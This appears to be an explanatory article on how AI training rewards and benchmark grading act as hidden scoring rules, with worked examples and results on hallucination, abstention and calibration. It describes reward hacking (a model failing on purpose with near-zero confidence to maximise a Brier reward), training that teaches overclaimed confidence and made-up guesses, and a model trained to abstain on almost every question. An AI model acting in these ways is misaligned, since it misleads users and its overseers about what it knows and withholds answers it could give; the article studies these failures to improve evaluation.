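# Hidden improper scoring rules in AI rewards and pass-fail evaluations

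## What a scoring rule rewards and how a pass mark can hide one

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns points to a report once the outcome is known. In the textbook case, a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, and the formula converts her forecast and the next day's weather into points. Statisticians, meteorologists and economists have studied such formulas since around 1950, mainly asking whether a forecaster who cares only about points does best by reporting what she believes. The rule is proper if she does, and improper if some other report would score higher on average. Under an improper rule, people who rely on her forecasts will get numbers shifted from what she believes towards whatever scores best.

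Many of the rewards and tests used to build and evaluate AI systems are scoring rules, though nobody designed them as such. A training program gives a language model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, counts matches with an answer key. A safety evaluation checks whether a model's score is above a threshold. Each is a scoring rule because its payoff depends on both the model's output and a fact about which the model was uncertain. The cut-offs, tolerances and unequal penalties in these payoffs affect which answers, confidence statements and levels of effort score best, whether or not anyone intended them to.

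Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster under an arbitrary scoring system often finds it easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather, and ends up "hedging" or "playing the system". He thought it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to find a general scheme that didn't influence forecasters in this way, but he offered a formula that seemed to avoid the problem for forecasts stated as probabilities.

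### The definitions and a test

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the standard definitions. Suppose a reporter believes that an event has probability q and reports r. The rule gives one score if the event happens and another if it does not, so her expected score is the average of the two, weighted by q and 1 − q. The rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, r = q. It is strictly proper if, for every q, all other reports have a lower expected score. It is weakly proper if it is proper but, for some beliefs, a dishonest report has the same expected score as the honest one. It is improper if, for some beliefs, a dishonest report has a higher expected score than the honest one.

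*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that classification accuracy, the share of correct classifications, is not a proper scoring rule, while Gneiting and Raftery list it as proper but not strictly proper. The difference is only in terminology, because the guide uses "proper" to mean "strictly proper".

The definitions give a test for any payoff, whatever its label. An evaluator lists the reports open to the model and the outcomes that could follow, and writes down the payoff for each combination. The evaluator then calculates each report's expected payoff under the model's belief and checks whether the honest report has the highest.

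### A 70% belief under three rules

A reporter thinks an event is 70% likely and reports a probability r. A linear score gives her r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. This rewards her for exaggerating, though it looks fair because her score rises with the probability she put on what actually happened. Her expected score is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1. An honest report of 70% has an expected score of 0.58, and a report of 100% has 0.70. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the linear score is improper because, unless the belief is exactly one half, a report of 0 or 1 has the highest expected score.

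The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared distance between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. (Brier's own version sums the penalty over both outcomes, so it is twice as large.) If the event has probability 0.7 and the report is r, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which rearranges to 0.21 + (r − 0.7)². The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty and is the same for every report. The other term is the added penalty for misreporting. It is zero only at r = 0.7, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

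The last rule checks only which side of 50% the report is on, and gives 1 point if the outcome falls on that side. Every report above 50% then has an expected score of 0.70, whether it is 51%, 70% or 99%. No report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but others tie with it, so the rule is weakly proper.

Expected payoffs for the 70% belief, with the Brier score turned into a payoff by subtracting the penalty from 1:

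| Report | Linear | 1 − Brier penalty | Side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On a graph of expected payoff against belief, each report is a straight line, because it fixes one payoff for each outcome. A reporter who wants points picks the line that is highest at her belief. Under a proper rule, no line is higher than the honest report's at that belief, and the upper edge of all the lines is a convex curve, which sags like a hanging rope. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a rule is proper exactly when each report's line touches some convex curve at the reported belief and never rises above it. The rule is strictly proper when the curve has no straight stretches. For the Brier payoff the curve is 1 − q(1 − q), which bends everywhere. For the side-of-50%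 rule it is a V with its point at 50%. All reports on the same side of 50% share the line that forms that arm of the V, so they tie.

Weak properness guarantees little, because even a tiny outside incentive can break a tie between an honest report and a dishonest one. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) points out that mixing in any amount of a strictly proper rule makes a weakly proper rule strict, but a small amount adds only a small incentive to be honest. If the side-of-50% rule makes up 99% of the payoff and the Brier payoff 1%, an honest report of 70% beats a report of 99% by only about 0.0008 in expectation, so almost any bonus for sounding sure would outweigh it.

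The test also depends on a complete list of possible reports, and designers tend to leave out those they didn't foresee. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that give an answer and a confidence, which is the probability that the answer is correct. If the Brier penalty on this confidence is the whole reward, a model with a 70% chance of being right can state 70% and expect a reward of −0.21. It can also give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence near zero, and get a reward of almost 0, which is the maximum. The Brier score is strictly proper for the confidence, but when it is used to reward the answer and the confidence together, it rewards failing on purpose. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the wider problem, usually called "reward hacking", as a model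 in training settling on an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

### Why a pass mark counts as a scoring rule

This also applies to tests that never ask for a probability. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) criticize experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. They argue that an experimenter sets up a decision problem whenever there is some uncertainty about the state of the world and a consistent way to score responses, whether or not she thinks in those terms. A yes or no then works as a report, because it reveals which side of some threshold the respondent's belief is on.

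Hullman and colleagues give the example of a participant who must decide whether to book a flight that may be late, with the heaviest penalty for booking a flight that turns out late. Suppose that booking a punctual flight earns 1 point, booking a late one loses 3, and declining earns 0. If the chance of delay is d, booking has an expected payoff of (1 − d) − 3d, or 1 − 4d, which is positive only when d is below 25%. A participant who puts the chance of delay at 30% should decline, even though she thinks the flight will probably leave on time. An experimenter would therefore be wrong to conclude from her "no" that she expects a delay. In Hullman and colleagues' terms, a scoring rule gives an action its meaning by determining which beliefs make that action the best choice.

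This raises the question of whether a pass mark can be improper at all. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) proves that if a decision maker always takes the best action given a forecast, the payoff of any decision task is a proper scoring rule for that forecast, and that every proper scoring rule arises from some decision task. So a reader who knows the payoff, and trusts the respondent to maximize it, can infer a range of beliefs from the response. Many scoring rules are hidden, though. They do harm when a reader who does not know the payoff, or forgets it, takes the response at face value and reads a flat assertion as knowledge, a stated 99% as near-certainty, or a low test score as lack of ability.

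Even people who set out to score probabilities carefully can end up using an improper rule. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that Good Judgement Open, a public forecasting site, and other sites on Cultivate Labs software use an improper scoring rule. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs gets a better expected score by entering a much higher probability than she holds. Meteorologists often convert scores into "skill scores", which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery note that this conversion generally makes a proper score improper, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts grows.

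### Thresholds, windows and unequal penalties

Most hidden scoring rules have one of three shapes, or some mixture of them.

A threshold payoff jumps at a cut-off and is constant on either side. In an exam with a pass mark of 50, for example, marks of 10 and 49 both fail, and marks of 51 and 95 both pass. An extra hour of revision can improve the result only for a student who might otherwise fail.

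A window payoff rewards a result only if it falls inside a range. For example, a customer might pay a courier only for parcels that arrive between 2:00 and 3:00. A parcel that arrives at 2:30 earns the same as one that arrives at 2:59, and one that arrives at 3:05 earns nothing. The courier does best by leaving at whatever time gives him the highest chance of arriving within the hour, which may not be the time that gets him there at 2:30 on average.

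An asymmetric payoff penalises an error in one direction more than the same error in the other. For example, missing a train by ten minutes is worse than arriving ten minutes early and waiting on the platform. Sensible travellers therefore leave home earlier than their honest estimate of the travel time requires, and anyone who inferred that estimate from their departure time would get it wrong.

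### What a payoff does to effort

So far the payoff has affected only what a reporter with a fixed belief says, but payoffs also affect what people and models try to do. Suppose that a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, that the pass mark is 100, and that results follow a bell curve centered on whatever one aims for, with a standard deviation of 10. Each unit of aim takes effort worth 0.005. Someone who aims at 100 passes half the time and spends effort worth 0.50, so her net payoff is zero. Aiming at 110 raises the chance of passing to 84% and the net payoff to 0.29. At 120 the chance is 98% and the net payoff is 0.38. At 130 the net payoff falls to 0.35, because the extra effort outweighs the higher chance of passing. The best aim is about 120.4, or about two standard deviations above the mark, where one more unit of aim adds just 0.005 to the chance of passing. If the standard deviation were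 5, the best aim would be about 112.

Now double the cost to 0.01 per unit. The best serious attempt aims at about 117 and passes 95% of the time, but it costs 1.17 to win a prize of 1, so it is better not to try and get a net payoff of zero. As the cost rises past roughly 0.0082 per unit, the best aim drops abruptly from about 118 to zero. An evaluator who saw only the results could easily mistake a small rise in the cost of effort for a collapse in ability.

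The scoring rule also affects how much research a forecaster does. Suppose she starts at 50% and could do some research that would move her to either 30% or 70%. The research would raise her expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.79 under the Brier payoff in the table above, and from 0.50 to 0.70 under the side-of-50% rule. If she needs a gain of at least 0.10 to justify the research, she will do it only under the cruder side-of-50% rule. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) shows this more generally with a forecaster who can flip a coin any number of times before stating its bias. She reports honestly under every proper rule, but how many times she flips depends on the rule. Li and colleagues prove that, when payoffs must stay between 0 and 1, the strongest incentive to do the research comes from a step-shaped rule whose V has its point at the forecaster's starting belief. In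 *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) find a similar structure for forecasters who dislike risk. They also cite a result by Wu that forecasts are most precise under a window rule, which gives the full budget for a report close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise.

So a cut-off can be the best available way to make someone work, even though it makes the final report less informative.

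### How a payoff reaches a model

A human forecaster reads the rules and adjusts. A language model can also be told the payoffs, in its prompt. If the prompt states that a wrong answer loses two points and "I don't know" scores zero, the model has to estimate its chance of being right and decide whether to answer. If the prompt omits the payoffs, the model has to guess them. Experiments on people often have the same defect. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flawed human decisions and found that only 10 had given participants enough information to identify the best decision. When participants do not know how their responses will be scored, they guess at different goals, and nobody can tell a bad decision from a good decision for another goal.

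A model can learn through reinforcement learning without reading the rule that scores it. The model produces several responses to the same question, with some randomness in each, and a program gives each response a reward. An update to the model's internal numbers then makes the better-rewarded responses more likely and the worse-rewarded ones less likely, and the process repeats with new questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast news events using groups of eight responses, and counted a response as better if its reward was above the group's average.

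A small example shows how this turns a scoring rule into behaviour. Say the model's four responses to a question put an event at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and that on questions of this kind the event happens 70% of the time. Whenever it happens, the 90% forecast scores best and training pushes towards it. Whenever it does not, the push goes the other way. Averaged over many such questions, each forecast beats or misses the group average by these amounts:

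| Forecast | Linear | Brier | Side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.06 | +0.005 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.02 | +0.015 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.02 | +0.005 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.06 | −0.025 | 0 |

The linear score pushes the model's forecast towards certainty, the Brier score brings it to around 70%, and the side-of-50% rule leaves it unchanged.

The way a model is updated can make a proper scoring rule reward the wrong forecast, much as converting to skill scores does. A common version of this training method divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues left that step out because it makes the strength of the learning signal depend on which forecasts happened to be in the group. In the example above, the four Brier rewards lie closer together when the event happens than when it does not, so the division strengthens the push towards 90% and weakens the push back. The average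 push is then +0.38 for the 90% forecast and −0.03 for the honest one, so training with a strictly proper reward now encourages overclaiming, or reporting more confidence than one has.

The linear score can arise even when no one states a probability. Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B, and A is right on 70% of such questions. If the model picks A with probability r and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, its expected reward is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which is the linear score again. Training on correctness alone therefore pushes r towards 1, and how often the model picks A no longer indicates how often A is right. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on training decision models, makes the same observation and corrects the problem by subtracting the model's probability for the chosen answer from the reward, so that the updates follow the Brier score on average.

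Selecting models by an improper score can favor overconfident ones without changing any model. A developer may train several versions and keep the one with the best benchmark score, or a customer may pick from the top of a leaderboard. Suppose two forecasting models have the same information, and the right forecast for both is 70%. One forecasts 70% and the other 100%. Under a linear score they average 0.58 and 0.70, so a developer who keeps the higher scorer keeps the overconfident model. The leaderboards people use for such choices contain many hidden improper scoring rules. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, abstaining, for example by answering "I don't know", always has a lower expected score than the best guess.

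All the derivations above assume an agent that maximizes its expected payoff, but real agents may not, and people often dislike risk. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid up to 100 under a Brier-type rule. The honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% earns 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer that certain 75. Liu and Saona find that, apart from some special cases for reports of complete certainty, only two kinds of rule stay proper at every level of caution. One kind ignores the report, and the other pays a fixed amount if the outcome named as more likely occurs and a smaller fixed amount if it does not. The second kind is the side-of-50% rule, so a designer who knows nothing about the reporter's attitude to risk can count on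 little more than an honest answer about which outcome the reporter thinks is more likely.

A trained model may also fall short of the ideal maximizer because it gets only a limited number of updates. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the same 7,076 questions for the same 200 steps with five different rewards. All five were strictly proper, so in theory the same forecasts would maximize the expected value of each. The resulting models were tested on 965 new questions for expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, where 0 is best. The error ranged from 0.043 with a logarithmic reward to 0.095 with a reward that concentrates its weight near 50%, compared with 0.110 before training. The reward with the worst result is also the most like a threshold payoff, since it is nearly flat away from the middle.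 This fits the example above, in which a flat payoff gave training no signal for changing the forecasts. The main comparison used only one training run per reward, so the exact ranking may be partly due to chance.

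## Question benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong

Most question benchmarks score only accuracy and don't collect the model's confidence in its answers, so "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose a benchmark asks a model for the birthdays of people it knows nothing about. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores about 0.003 per question on average, while abstaining scores 0. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that guesses will give about 27 right answers and about 9,973 false ones, and it will rank above a model that abstains every time and states nothing false.

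Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) return to the proof from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in the journal *Nature*. It assumes that abstaining always scores 0 and that some possible answer would score 1. Since the number of possible answers is finite, at least one of them must have a positive chance of being right. That answer has an expected score above 0, so it beats abstaining. (They also show that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces some false statements even if the text contains none.)

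Accuracy is weakly proper when a model is asked only for its likeliest answer, but it becomes improper once the model may also answer "I don't know." A model with no idea of someone's birthday would honestly say so, but a made-up date has a higher expected score. A reader therefore can't tell from an answer on such a test whether the model was 1% or 99% sure.

### How common this scoring is

Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 and found ten benchmarks on them. These include the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA; SWE-bench, in which models repair real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining.

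The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations (plausible, confident falsehoods) scores 5 or 6. "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, so a model may still do better by making something up.

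Ten benchmarks from four leaderboards are not a random sample. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the right answer. In one example, the question is who probably planted a bomb, and the only information given is that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene. But these tests get much less attention than the headline rankings.

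Humanity's Last Exam also prompts models for their confidence and reports a calibration error next to accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 0% if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all correct.

The practice has continued since the survey. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October 2026. A tenth of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. According to its published methodology, the company prompts models to give a confidence score with every answer but grades only whether the answer is correct.

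### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Developers often quote accuracy on it as a headline figure, although its creators did not intend this. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models from 2025 on it, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction that only correct answers count and that the model should guess if unsure.

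| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered, compared with 21% for o4-mini. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would have put GPT-5-mini first.

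The instruction to guess reversed the order, putting GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini in accuracy. GPT-5-mini had scored lower without it because it declined questions that o4-mini guessed at, not because it knew less. With the instruction, it answered an additional 62% or so of the test's questions but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy, so roughly one in eleven of the added answers was right. Most of its earlier abstentions had therefore been sensible, but each one counted as a failure in the accuracy score.

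Kalai and colleagues argue that such scores influence development because developers use them to choose data, model designs and training methods. This is plausible, but they document no case of a developer rejecting a more cautious model for its lower accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so accuracy on that benchmark does not always decide whether a model is released.

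### The answering threshold

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as many human exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses L, and abstaining earns 0. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is above zero only if p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the answering threshold is

t = L/(1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues trace the approach to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studied machines that classify patterns and can reject a pattern when they are too unsure. The table gives the expected score from answering at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Abstaining always scores 0, so a model should answer only where the entry is positive.

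| Chance of being right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answering threshold | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

An evaluator can get the same thresholds by giving partial credit for abstention. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, −3 and 0, which is the rule with a penalty of 3. Because every score is converted in the same way, the best response doesn't change.

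At L = 3, a model that maximizes its score answers only when it is at least 75% sure, but its answer doesn't show whether it was 76% or 99% sure. The formula assumes one attempt per question. Tests that count the best of several attempts add a reason to guess.

A penalty for false statements affects whether a model answers only if the model can avoid the penalty by abstaining. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark that gives a document no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This discourages a model from adding doubtful claims that the task doesn't need. But a model that submits nothing also gets no credit, so the rule gives it no reason to decline a task it will probably get wrong.

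The choice of L depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues compare a made-up expansion of an acronym, which is a nuisance, with a made-up weight limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking fits any threshold above 0% and below 100%, so it doesn't determine when a model should answer.

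Grading errors also move the threshold for answering. Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such judges sometimes pass long answers that are wrong. Suppose a judge passes a fifth of all wrong answers. A model with probability p of being right has probability p + 0.2(1 − p) of getting the point, so at a penalty of 3 it should answer whenever p is above about 69%, rather than 75%. If the judge passes wrong answers more often when they are long, padding an answer also raises the expected score.

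### A check that makes models abstain

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard against hallucination seems worth adopting. A model answers the same question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it says "I don't know". Made-up facts tend to vary between attempts, so disagreement suggests the model is guessing.

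They ran the check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition the question did not mention scoring, and in the other it gave the credit for abstaining. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
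| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy. The check lowers it for all four models, so a developer who went by accuracy would reject the check. The second column scores the same responses but subtracts a point for each error, and the check raises all four of those scores.

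The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, it falls from about 44% of all questions to 14%, while right answers fall by only 7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro has the worst result of the four, with right answers falling by 10 percentage points and wrong ones by 19. Even for Gemini, the check raises the total score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

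So the penalty is enough to make the check worth adopting, whether or not the question mentions a penalty. When the penalty is 1 and the check isn't used, stating the penalty raises Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. For Grok 4, this gain is about as large as the one from the check, and it needs no extra calls to the model.

The third column has no penalty, which makes abstaining pointless, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The small gains in that column show that a second attempt helps a model to guess, not that a model can abstain without losing accuracy. In the same column, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy without any check was 0.37 on the plain questions and 0.46 when the question told it to guess, so the usual score had understated its knowledge by 9 points.

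At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the scoring. A model that always abstained would have scored 0. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although it should have answered only when it was more than 75% sure. At a penalty of 9, it means that fewer than 90% were right. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. The check improved the scores at these penalties too.

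Kalai and colleagues describe this small demonstration as stylized. They used default settings, did not tune the check, and did not account for the extra work of producing at least two answers and a judgement for every question. They also tested only questions about short facts, which suit a consistency check because two answers are easy to compare. A model that makes the same mistake twice will still pass the check.

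### Stating the scoring in the question

Kalai and colleagues use the experiment to argue for "open rubrics", questions that state how the grader will treat errors and abstentions. For example, the prompt might say that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If the test has no penalty for wrong answers, the prompt would say that only right answers count and invite a guess.

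The SimpleQA results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show how much scores can depend on a model's guess about an unstated scoring rule. Stating the rule removes that source of error. It also lets an evaluator ask the same question with several different penalties for wrong answers and see whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

They want developers to change existing benchmarks in this way instead of adding more hallucination tests. A new test that rewards caution has little effect if ten better-known ones penalize it. Artificial Analysis has done something similar in its Decision Index, which includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline.

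The main weakness of the proposal, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real users, such as someone asking about a drug interaction, seldom state a penalty for wrong answers. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess when a question doesn't include one. On the plain questions, the scores above imply that Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 about a third of the time. That difference matters to users, and a test that always states the scoring would not measure it.

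A benchmark could instead leave the penalty unstated and set it according to the harm an error would do in each case. This would test whether a model can match its caution to the potential harm. But someone would have to assign a number to the harm from each kind of error, and a model whose answers reflected a different but reasonable estimate would lose points.

Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained also ignores hedged answers. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model is 60% sure that it was 1932. "Probably 1932, but I'm not certain" gives the user the best guess and a warning. But the grader has to count it as right or wrong, so with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the expected score is −0.60, and the model would score higher by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple and say that benchmarks should eventually handle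 phrases such as "I would guess". Training on the same penalties raises further problems because the model changes its answers in response to them.

### What AA-Omniscience rewards

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers and already counts towards a widely used ranking. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives no points for abstaining. The result runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. In the terms above, the penalty L is 1, so the answering threshold is 50%.

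In the first results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the highest score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the strong showing of Anthropic's models to a low hallucination rate, and that of OpenAI's and xAI's models to accuracy.

Scores then rose quickly, and Anthropic's models began earning them differently. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had set a record with a score of 43, answering 65% of questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis attributed the record to accuracy rather than to a low hallucination rate.

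Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly, instead of abstaining or answering in part. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%. A 50% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, so the 1.8-point rise in wrong answers cancelled the 1.8-point rise in right ones, and the overall score stayed level. Ordinary accuracy would have shown an improvement, while a penalty of 3 would have lowered the score by 3.6 points.

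In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with a harder set of 3,000, dropping many that most models could answer, so newer scores are not comparable with older ones. On the new leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Graders now use four categories, including one for partial answers, but still have none for hedged answers.

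The leader is not the most accurate model. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right, and a score of 46 means that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which, with a score of 54, implies that it gets about 58.6% right and only 4.6% wrong. The same responses would give these scores under other penalties:

| Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
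| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 17 |

The order changes at a penalty of about 0.5. The bottom rows probably overstate the gap, because a model told of a higher penalty might abstain more. Still, the 8-point difference on the leaderboard is of little use to someone who would lose a lot from a wrong answer.

The hallucination rate is a bad target on its own, since a model can reach 0% by never answering. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, below that of every leading model.

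The Intelligence Index does not use the benchmark's main score. According to the methodology of Artificial Analysis, accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. If a is the share of right answers and w the share of wrong ones, the benchmark contributes

10a + 5(1 − w/(1 − a))

points to the index. This has no fixed answering threshold. Another right answer raises a, but it also leaves fewer questions that the model did not get right, so its existing errors become a larger share of them. If h is the hallucination rate, answering one more question instead of abstaining pays only when the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), are above 1/(2(1 − a) − h). A model with 20% right and 20% wrong should answer when it is more than about 43% sure. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the threshold is about 58%.

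If 2(1 − a) − h is zero or negative, no degree of certainty is high enough for answering to score better than declining. Take a model that gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong and declines 10, which is close to the results of Claude Fable 5.1. It earns 8.36 index points. If it correctly answers one of the questions it declined, it drops to 8.35. If it instead replaces one of its original wrong answers with the right one, it gets 8.51, but replacing that wrong answer with "I don't know" gets it 8.52.

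## Training that penalizes wrong answers and pays nothing for abstaining

The benchmark rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a fixed penalty of L for a wrong answer can also serve as a training reward. The answering threshold is still L/(1 + L), and developers hope training will make the model follow it even on questions that come without scoring instructions.

Stating the penalty in the prompt is often not enough to make models abstain when they should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and score 0 for abstaining. On math, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong, even at penalties that made abstaining the better choice.

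### What TruthRL gained

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a penalty of 1, which puts the answering threshold at 50%. They trained small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared this three-valued reward with a correctness-only reward, which treats abstaining like a wrong answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it could consult retrieved documents:

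| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Correctness only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Correctness-only training produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. Compared with that training, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the errors. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method got right, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time.

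Without documents, the drop in wrong answers came with a smaller drop in right answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% on average across four benchmarks, and right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 for abstaining. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, these move the threshold for answering to 75% and 25% confidence. As predicted, abstention rose to 34% with the +0.5 reward and fell to 15% with the −0.5 reward. They concluded that a reward of 0 was best because it gave the highest "truthfulness", which they define as right answers minus wrong ones. But that measure is identical to the three-valued reward with 0 for abstaining, so it favors the model trained on that reward. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with the +0.5 reward scores higher, roughly 52 to 49.

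When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on all but about 3.6% of questions and got essentially none of those right. A crude checker can reject right answers because of their wording, which makes answering appear to earn less reward on average than abstaining.

### How a model can learn to refuse everything

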